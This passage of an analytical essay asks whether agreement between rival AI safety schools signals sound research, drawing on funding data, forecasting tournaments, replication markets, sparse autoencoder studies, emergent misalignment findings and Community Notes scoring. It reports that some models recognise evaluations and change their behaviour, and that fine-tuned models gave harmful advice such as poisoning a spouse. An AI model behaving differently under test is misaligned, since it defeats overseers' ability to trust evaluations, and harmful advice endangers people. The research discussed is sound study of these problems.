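Other documents suggest that the field largely agrees. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) reported the result in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Chinese universities, officials from government safety institutes, and members of smaller groups such as Redwood Research and MIRI. They gave their own views rather than their employers'.

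The document sets out research in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. It includes work from nearly every school, covering benchmarks, interpretability, scalable oversight, formal proofs of safety and the theory of advanced agents. A researcher who thinks only one of these approaches can work could support the document because it includes that approach. The document doesn't commit anyone to fund or carry out the research.

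Song and colleagues acknowledge some of the differences. They write that "alignment" has many definitions, some of them incompatible, and that current research concentrates on behaviour because scientists do not know what goals, if any, today's systems have. They therefore adopt a working definition of alignment as making AI behave as intended, without claiming that it is better than others. A theorist of agents may think this leaves out the hard part, but could still support more "alignment research" in this sense. Song and colleagues also note that experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI, which some consider implausible and others likely.

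Public descriptions of the document were less careful. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped write it, told Euronews (2025) that an earlier summit in Paris had left the false impression that people disagreed about AI safety, and that Singapore's government had been clever to show that "there is an agreement". The official announcement, Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes experts who came together to "identify and demonstrate consensus". Like the geneticists of 1956, the organisers had a reason to appear united. Eight of them wrote a first draft, and participants suggested changes over several rounds. The published account of this process does not mention a vote or any way to record dissent.

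A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and reports "a high level of expert agreement" on priorities. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth main area, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Nobody from MIRI or Redwood Research is on the new list of contributors. The agreement may therefore span more countries than the first one but fewer schools.

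Both documents contain some agreement that may have gone against the contributors' interests. Employees of AI companies helped write reports recommending that outside auditors have secure access to companies' systems, which their employers might well find inconvenient. But the contributors all agreed that certain questions deserve study, and researchers can agree on that while disagreeing about whether any particular paper has answered one of them.

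### Money, employers and training

The schools get much of their money from the same sources. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million (72%) | $1 billion (54%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million (13%) |
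| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (11%) | $200 million (11%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (6%) | $64 million (3%) |
| All others with an estimate | $62 million (11%) | $338 million (18%) |

A common measure of concentration is the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. Manifund's figures give 1.8 funders for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, although they include estimates for eight funders in 2025 and thirteen in 2026. The figures are rough because they count some money twice when one funder gives through another, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

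There are fewer separate donors than the list suggests. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn, a contributor to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Moskovitz and Tallinn also support a new fund, Lightcone Commons. The OpenAI Foundation is a large new donor, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has an interest in how people judge the company's systems.

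Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it provides "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money and that other funders can correct its blind spots. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. New donors may not bring new judgement. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars, but that most of this money depends on a "tiny number" of advisers to find and vet projects.

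Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that a dominant funder's blind spots can spread to everyone it funds. Lewars recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. More funders of a similar size could disagree with each other and fund projects that one of them had wrongly turned down. Lewars advises donors and runs a fund, and admits that this is a conflict of interest. Lewars also raises a good objection, which is that new foundations might make the same mistakes if they hired from the same small pool.

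Funding probably matters more by influencing who can stay in the field and which assumptions they start from than by influencing what researchers say about each other's papers. Funders don't dictate those comments, and a researcher is unlikely to lose funding for pointing out a statistical error. Agent foundations researchers are a partial exception. An older forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in …*, reports that Coefficient Giving, under its earlier name, had put most agent foundations work below its funding bar. Those who carried on without its money were less beholden to it, but there were probably fewer of them to review papers.

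Projects with the same donor are not always chosen by the same people. Lightcone Commons asks outside evaluators to recommend grants, and they include Yudkowsky and Soares as well as people with quite different views. Moskovitz's money can therefore reach a project through Coefficient Giving's staff or through some of the field's best-known pessimists. Knowing who chose the researchers is more useful than knowing who funded them when judging whether two endorsements are independent.

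Employers may matter more than donors. Arb Research lists teams at Anthropic for scalable oversight, interpretability and the evaluation of alignment, and Google DeepMind has a similar range. Researchers from three of the schools therefore often work for the same company. If an oversight researcher and an interpretability researcher at one company both endorse the lie-detecting probe, they bring different skills, but both have a stake in the company being able to show that its models are safe. Choosing reviewers from two companies helps only partly, since Google has invested in Anthropic. Nonprofits have overlapping ties too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among FAR.AI's main backers.

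Coefficient Giving also helps shape who enters the field. Kairos, which began by supporting university AI safety groups, has raised $50 million from it for two years of work. Training newcomers from every school to check for leaked test data makes their verdicts more reliable and easier to compare. But if they all learn the same doubtful premise, they will agree more often without being right more often.

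The field is also small enough that one person can have several roles in it. The writer Scott Alexander sat on CaML's panel, shared its poll with readers of Astral Codex Ten, and evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons. Language models may also be becoming a shared influence. Field used Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews, and Lewars thanks Claude for feedback on a draft. If reviewers from rival schools ask the same model to look for flaws in a paper, they could all miss the flaws it misses.

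### Assumptions that the schools may share

Common funders and employers weaken agreement as evidence most if they lead the schools to share false beliefs. One such belief may be that future AI systems will resemble today's language models. Several of Field's respondents rejected it outright, and one thought that neural networks could never produce AGI. Some people inside the field also had doubts. Adam Gleave told McLean that companies might run out of training data first. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough.

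Seven of McLean's interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be broadly like a language model, and four did not. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that deep learning had produced every breakthrough since 2010 and saw no reason for that to change. The case for this view is stronger now that agents built on language models can do their own research. Two of the seven also thought that researchers should concentrate on language models, however likely these are to lead to human-level AI, because people can already study them. That is a good reason to fund the work, but not to believe a paper's claim that its results will hold for a different kind of system. Agent theorists try not to rely on any particular design, so their agreement is most useful when a paper makes such a claim.

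Critics also question whether results on small or artificial cases carry over to powerful systems. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes views ranging from the belief that a method that aligns today's systems should also align much more capable ones to the belief that success today is no evidence at all. The essay suggests that this disagreement may be the main obstacle to agreement on the foundations of the field. Song and colleagues defend artificial cases by comparing them to mice with induced diseases, which let medical researchers study a treatment before they try it on people. But medical researchers then run trials on people, and alignment researchers may have no safe way to take the equivalent step.

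The schools argue about this openly, so it is hardly a blind spot they all share. A more specific version of the assumption, that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, is harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can now recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. When Apollo Research evaluated Claude 4.6, the model wrote so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. These statements made the problem easy to see. Without them, several schools could have accepted the same misleading results.

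Finally, some critics say that alignment researchers treat an institutional problem as a technical one. One of Field's respondents thought that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another worried about slow harms such as rising inequality. Some of McLean's interviewees said that neglecting policy had been one of the field's mistakes. Both versions of the Singapore Consensus exclude policy research. Song and colleagues reply that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. Bengio and colleagues go further and say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. The leaders who answered the February 2026 survey seem to agree. Only 15% of them put technical safety research among the areas most in need of significantly more resources, well behind advocacy and policy.

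Few people in the field seem to believe that technical work is enough, but the assumption can still enter a paper unnoticed. Companies' behavior doesn't affect whether the lie-detecting probe catches 95% of lies. But if the authors conclude that the probe will keep the public safe, they are also assuming that a company facing a costly delay will act when the probe raises an alarm. An interpretability researcher and a theorist of agents could both check every technical step without questioning that assumption, while a specialist in corporate regulation might question it first.

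## When rival groups agreed and the answer later came in, were they right?

Nobody has asked the rival schools of alignment research to judge a large set of papers and then checked which papers turned out to be sound. Forecasting contests come closest, because opposed groups make predictions and events later settle some of them. Social scientists have also tested whether experts can predict which published experiments will replicate. Alignment research itself has only scattered cases, two of which are documented well enough to trace.

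### Forecasters who disagreed about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and they could earn bonuses for reasons that persuaded others.

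The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the AI forecasts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

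Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, since four months of exchanging arguments should have changed some forecasts. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants offered more practical explanations in comments on the announcement. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

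The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls in spring 2023, with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments.

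Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The concerned group gave more weight to long theoretical arguments than the sceptics, who doubted them and wanted demonstrations. This resembles the difference between theorists of agents and empirical researchers.

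People this hard to persuade are unlikely to agree out of politeness. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%, without either group wearing down the other. But both groups could have read the same papers and extrapolated the same trends.

### What happened when the questions resolved

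By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

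| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better on all four outcomes, but neither group thought any of them more likely than not. The two groups disagreed sharply about the dangers of AI, yet both thought success on the olympiad so soon was very improbable, and both were wrong. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would probably have missed all four outcomes, so these are not four separate failures.

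Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Both were too low, so their average, $4.00, was further from the actual cost than the superforecasters' median. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the two medians were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

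The forecasts look better across the whole set of questions. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain. But many questions were about unlikely events, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and almost everyone was right when those events didn't happen. Predicting no change was more accurate than the typical individual, and the median forecasts were only slightly more accurate than that. They showed no advantage over extending current trends. Much of the correct agreement was therefore on questions that required little insight.

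The scores also did not settle who was right about the larger risk. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophe. For questions that would not resolve for decades, the institute had rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. Someone can predict a community's opinion well without knowing whether it is correct.

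More recent forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for several tests with models' actual scores. The predictions were about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts had relied on the test's reputation for difficulty instead of extending the trend. The people forecasting 2025 progress were looking less far ahead than the 2022 forecasters, and they had already seen how quickly scores could rise.

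### Predicting which experiments will replicate

Forecasts of AI scores test beliefs about the world, but replication studies come closer to testing whether research is sound. Experts judge a published finding, and another team then repeats the experiment, usually with more participants. In a prediction market on a replication, researchers buy and sell contracts that pay out only if the finding holds up. The price is treated as the group's estimate of the probability that it will, and a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success.

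*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly, and surveys that asked researchers for their own estimates predicted 71%. Trading exposes everyone to the group's opinion, so it is reassuring that estimates collected without trading were about as accurate.

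The accuracy of prediction markets varied between projects. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, and the market correctly predicted whether 18 of the findings would replicate. In an earlier project on 18 economics experiments, every market price was above 50%, which amounted to predicting that all the findings would replicate, but only 11 did. Those yes-or-no predictions therefore could not distinguish the findings that replicated from those that didn't.

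If the markets had been equally accurate on findings that replicated and findings that didn't, 73% accuracy would give a favourable prediction a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, slightly more than the 2.3 assumed for one school's endorsement in the running example. But forecasters were too optimistic. Market prices across the four projects implied that about 63% of the findings would replicate, and only about half did. A favourable prediction is therefore probably somewhat weaker evidence of replication than a ratio of 2.7, and an unfavourable one somewhat stronger evidence of failure.

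This is the best evidence that pooled expert opinion can track the quality of research. It does not show that agreement between rivals is better evidence than agreement in general, because the organisers did not divide forecasters into opposed schools. It also concerns whether results are true rather than whether papers are sound.

Social scientists also get much better feedback than alignment researchers. A replication team specifies in advance what will count as success, and the answer usually arrives within a few years. Because many findings have the same form, forecasters can learn that small samples and barely significant results are warning signs, and they know roughly how often such findings fail. An alignment researcher could learn in the same way to predict whether the lie-detecting probe would again catch 95% of lies told on command. But researchers can't yet learn this way whether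 such a probe result implies that a much more capable system is honest, because nobody has a record of many past inferences of that kind and which were correct.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few recognisable parts. If x is the list, the autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and approximates x as:

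x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training penalises the autoencoder for a poor approximation and for using many parts at once, so most of the weights fᵢ end up at zero. Interpretability researchers hoped each direction would correspond to a concept people could understand, such as a city or an intention to deceive.

In 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind was enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders. In the abstract of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call them "an effective technique" for finding interpretable features. That April the team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science.

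Researchers from the same school published doubts early in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested the method by using it to build probes. Its introduction says that surprisingly few negative results had been published, and that the successes each came from a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. In a later post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admitted that they had "really wanted" sparse autoencoders to win and had repeatedly been fooled by promising results. The advantage disappeared each time they worked hard on a simpler method for comparison.

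Google DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion that year. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders found a model's real concepts, the autoencoders should help with some practical task. They chose detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's internal state and checks whether it passes a threshold.

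The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used only one of the autoencoder's features could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the autoencoder's approximation instead of the original numbers, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

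The test covered one task and mainly one mid-sized model. The autoencoder had also helped the team find and remove misleading patterns in the data, which may have prevented some of the linear probe's mistakes. Smith and colleagues said their own results alone would not have been enough to change course. Other teams' failures with related uses, such as making a model forget information, also influenced them. They decided to give the method lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

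Seven of the eight people who signed this retreat had also signed the enthusiastic 2024 paper. By the reasoning given earlier, criticism from a school that wanted the work to succeed is strong evidence. The separate studies were not entirely independent, however. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team were also among the authors of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

The documented enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders came from one school, interpretability, so this is not a case of rivals agreeing and being wrong. Yudkowsky made an exception to his general pessimism for interpretability, but he was approving of the whole field rather than this method. Most of the enthusiasm was also about a direction for research. The 2024 finding that sparse autoencoders produce features people can often interpret may well be true. People were disappointed because they had hoped these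 features would be complete and reliable enough to beat simpler tools.

The method is still in use. Smith and colleagues expected it to remain useful for exploring mysterious behaviour, where nobody can train a probe because nobody knows in advance what to look for. A team at OpenAI soon used it this way. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team found a "toxic persona" feature that could predict and control emergent misalignment, a strange new kind of misbehaviour.

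### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported training models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The training data contained nothing else, but the models began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. When the researchers posed as someone tired of her husband, one model suggested muffins laced with antifreeze, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, according to a summary of the experiment in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

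The team made the discovery by accident. They had trained the models for a different project, on whether models can describe their own behavior, and noticed that these models rated their own alignment as low. Before publishing, the researchers showed colleagues who did not know the outcome a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that AI safety researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

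After publication, some people said the result had been obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the reactions. One commenter argued that a model trained to harm users in one way would naturally harm them in others, and Evans replied by citing the survey. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" was surprised by how far the effect spread, but not by its existence. Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted the result and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that models tie different kinds of good behaviour together. He added that someone might find a bug within a week. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who had no part in the work, took the result as clear evidence of an unsolved problem.

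A pessimist, an employee of an AI company and an outside academic all treated the finding as probably real, although they drew different conclusions from it. This is closer to agreement between schools than anything in the history of sparse autoencoders, but the evidence is remarks made within days or months, and nobody collected verdicts from each school.

Other teams soon checked the result. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reproduced it in 12 combinations of six models and four kinds of bad training data, including harmful medical advice and reckless financial advice. By November 2026, researchers had produced the effect under a wide range of training conditions, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Those who had accepted the basic observation early were right.

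The meaning of this observation is less clear. Li and colleagues dispute both versions of the popular explanation that bad training data make a model adopt an evil character or push its internal states in a general "misaligned" direction. They measured how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the bad training data, using the model's internal states from before it had seen those data. After training, the prompts most similar to the data drew the worst answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from the data and how evil the answers were. This pattern did not appear when they instead told a model to act evil. Rewriting some of the training data in a different format, such as medical advice in the form of code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

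These results count against the idea of one general evil direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, but neither closely resembled the direction from insecure code. The −0.73 figure overstates how predictable the behaviour is, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual answers. Their finding also came more than a year after the original one, so it does not show that any researcher was in a position to predict the outcome from a model's internal states beforehand.

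The related claim that a little good training data quickly reverses misalignment has held up less well. Several researchers had reported this, and Rao and colleagues at first found the same in one model, which recovered after about 40 examples of sound financial advice and then resisted further bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. An interpretability researcher and an empirical researcher might both have approved the first experiment, since neither had a special reason to check the length of the answers.

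Even the rate of misalignment depends partly on judgement. In most of these studies, another language model grades the answers, and the rate varies with the choice of grader, cut-off and questions. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.60 between their grader's scores and those of human annotators on 200 answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways. Two schools could therefore agree that a model is "20% misaligned" but mean different behaviour.

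### How far so few cases can go

Neither alignment case is a proper test of cross-school agreement. One school endorsed sparse autoencoders and later largely changed its mind. Researchers shared an expectation before the emergent misalignment result, but we can't tell from the published accounts which schools they came from. Their surprise at the result also doesn't show that they were badly calibrated, because someone who gives a 5% chance to each of twenty unrelated results should expect about one of them to happen.

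Two clear failures would still prove little. If 70% of papers endorsed by several schools were sound, two chosen at random would both be unsound 9% of the time. If only 50% were sound, both would be unsound 25% of the time. Two failures would therefore favour the 50% figure by less than three to one.

These cases are also not a random sample. People write about experts who were wrong, such as the doctors who blamed stomach ulcers on acid, but seldom about a paper that everyone correctly thought was sound. Suppose that rival schools endorse 100 papers and 70 are sound. If half of the 30 failures become well known but only one in twenty of the successes does, a historian will find 15 failures and three or four successes. Agreement would then appear to have been right about 19% of the time instead of 70%.

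The tournament and the replication projects largely avoid this problem because their organisers fixed the list of questions before anyone knew the answers. But they are biased towards questions that can be settled soon. The tournament's next answers are due in 2030, and its questions about extinction run to 2100.

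## Does scoring by agreement between opposed raters pick out accurate work?

The largest system that scores content by agreement between opposed raters is Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X (formerly Twitter). Users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other users rate each note, and X displays it under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This kind of scoring is called bridging. X publishes the ratings, which number in the hundreds of millions. Researchers can also check some of the notes against the facts, which they can't do with most alignment papers.

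### How the score works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which they built at Twitter when the feature still had that name. A rating counts as 1 if the rater finds a note helpful, 0.5 if somewhat helpful and 0 if not. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n as:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The general mean, μ, reflects how readily people approve of notes overall, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency. The last term multiplies the rater's position on an axis of opinion by the note's position on the same axis, so the predicted rating goes up if they are on the same side and down if they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the approval that leniency and opinion do not explain.

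The algorithm adjusts all the values together to bring its predictions closer to the actual ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike end up near each other on the axis. Nobody sets the axis's meaning or anyone's position on it in advance, but in practice the axis largely matches left-right politics. X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and it passes some further checks, one of which excludes notes too far from the centre of the axis.

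The algorithm also penalises large values, and the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on positions. It therefore explains as much approval as it can by shared opinion, and a note can get a high intercept only if people on both sides approve of it. The penalty matters most for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine extra ratings of zero. If r̄ is the average approval left after subtracting the mean, leniency and opinion, and k is the number of ratings, then:

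iₙ ≈ r̄ × k / (k + 9)

A note with an average leftover approval of 0.50 scores only 0.26 after ten ratings, and needs 36 to reach 0.40.

### Two schools and three papers

Suppose 90 empirical researchers and ten agent theorists rate three papers as sound or unsound. The first paper claims that the lie-detecting probe catches deception in ordinary use. The second claims only that the probe works on one model and one set of tasks. The third argues that no probe can detect a goal until someone defines what a goal is. In this example, the general mean is 0.35, everyone is equally lenient, and empirical researchers are at +1 on the axis and theorists at −1. The example omits the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

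| Paper | Empirical researchers who approve | Theorists who approve | All raters who approve | Paper's position | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claim about the probe | 90% | 10% | 82% | +0.40 | 0.15 |
| Narrow claim about the probe | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Theory of goals | 10% | 90% | 18% | −0.40 | 0.15 |

For the first paper, the formula gives 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.90 for empirical researchers and 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.40 = 0.10 for theorists. A simple vote would rank this paper first, because empirical researchers outnumber theorists. The bridging score ties it with the theory paper, and only the narrow paper passes the threshold of 0.40.

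That is an improvement if the size of a school is a poor guide to whether it is right. But the first and third papers would get the same score whichever of them was sound. Bridging can filter out errors that the schools disagree about, but the intercept still includes anything that both schools respond to, even a mistake. If 95% of each school approved of a fourth paper because nobody noticed that its training data had leaked into its test data, its intercept would be 0.60, the highest of all.

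A single axis can also miss real disagreements. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the algorithm to X's data with more than one axis and tested how well it predicted held-back ratings. A second axis reduced the typical error from 0.309 to 0.290, while a third reduced it only to 0.289. They interpret the first axis as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions. The second label is a guess based on where topics fall on the axis, but the axis captures more than a note's topic. A version fitted without any notes on COVID or Ukraine still used a second axis to predict how people would rate those notes.

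Alignment researchers probably don't differ along a single axis either. If the main axis separated theorists from empirical researchers, the algorithm would count approval by one of each as agreement between opposed raters, even if both worked for the same company and wanted its models to look safe. It would not count approval by two empirical researchers who agreed about methods, even if they had opposite views of that company.

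### Are the displayed notes accurate?

Wojcik and colleagues tested their bridging algorithm by surveying Twitter users, some of whom saw a tweet alone while others saw it with a note. In the December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, those who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than those who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. More people also found the bridging algorithm's notes helpful, by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats.

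The 41% figure is probably too high because the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. In a new survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, notes that scored well on the chosen algorithm reduced agreement by about 26%. The new survey did not include the older rule, so the evidence that bridging informs people better than a simple vote comes mainly from the first survey.

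Neither survey measured whether the notes were true. Contributors had flagged every tweet as potentially misleading, and the researchers counted a note as successful if it made people agree with the tweet less. A persuasive but false note would have passed this test. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a minimum standard of accuracy.

A study in the medical journal *JAMA* did check accuracy. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist examined a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that they judged 97% entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. This is encouraging but doesn't show how much of the accuracy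 comes from the bridging rule. If 90% of all proposed vaccine notes were accurate, 97% accuracy after selection would imply a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, but if 97% of the proposed notes were accurate, the rule would have added nothing.

To judge the scoring rule, researchers need to compare the notes that passed with those that failed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that 7% of notes rated helpful linked to a professional fact-checker, compared with 1% of those rated unhelpful. This suggests that the helpful notes were better sourced, though most notes in both groups had no such link.

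Wack and Warren (2026) allow a more direct comparison in *Fact-check?*. They collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in early 2026, and looked up how Community Notes had handled them. Contributors had written notes calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the posts Grok rated false and 10.0% of those it rated true. Among posts with such a note, X displayed one on 27.5% of those Grok rated false and 15.5% of those it rated true.

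If Grok's verdicts are correct, display has a likelihood ratio of 27.5/15.5, or about 1.8. About 71% of the posts that contributors had called misleading were false, compared with about 81% of those on which X displayed a note saying so. The rule therefore favoured accurate corrections, but less strongly than a single school's endorsement favours sound papers in the running example, where the ratio is 2.3. The writers' choice of which posts to criticise, with a ratio of about 2.5, separated false posts from true ones better than the raters did.

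This estimate is rough because Grok makes mistakes. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 58% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Random mistakes by Grok would make the rule look worse than it is, and so would notes that add missing context to a true post. More than a third of the notes displayed on posts judged true did not dispute the central claim. But some AI-written notes may come from models related to Grok, and errors they shared with it would make the rule look better than it is.

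### Truth and acceptability

These results are consistent with a score that measures how acceptable a note is and only partly tracks whether it is true. People with different opinions may both approve of a note because it is correct, or because it is polite, clearly written or hard to object to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites an internal Facebook study from 2020, in which comments that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher in quality. The signs of quality were less bullying and more respectful language, but a false comment can also be respectful.

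Opposed groups can also share a prejudice. *Bridging Systems*, by Ovadya and Thorburn, gives the example of people on the left and right who are prejudiced against the same minority. Ovadya and Thorburn want platforms to make more use of bridging, but they warn that it may not be enough on its own where the quality of information matters much more than mutual understanding. Judging whether an alignment paper is sound is such a case.

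On social media, defenders of this scoring have good reason to care whether people will accept a correction. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that a correction is useful only if the people who believed the false claim will accept it, and that approval from diverse viewpoints selects such corrections. This argument applies poorly to research, because a safety team that relies on a paper needs its conclusion to be right. A sound paper that offends half the field is more useful to the team than an unsound one that everybody likes.

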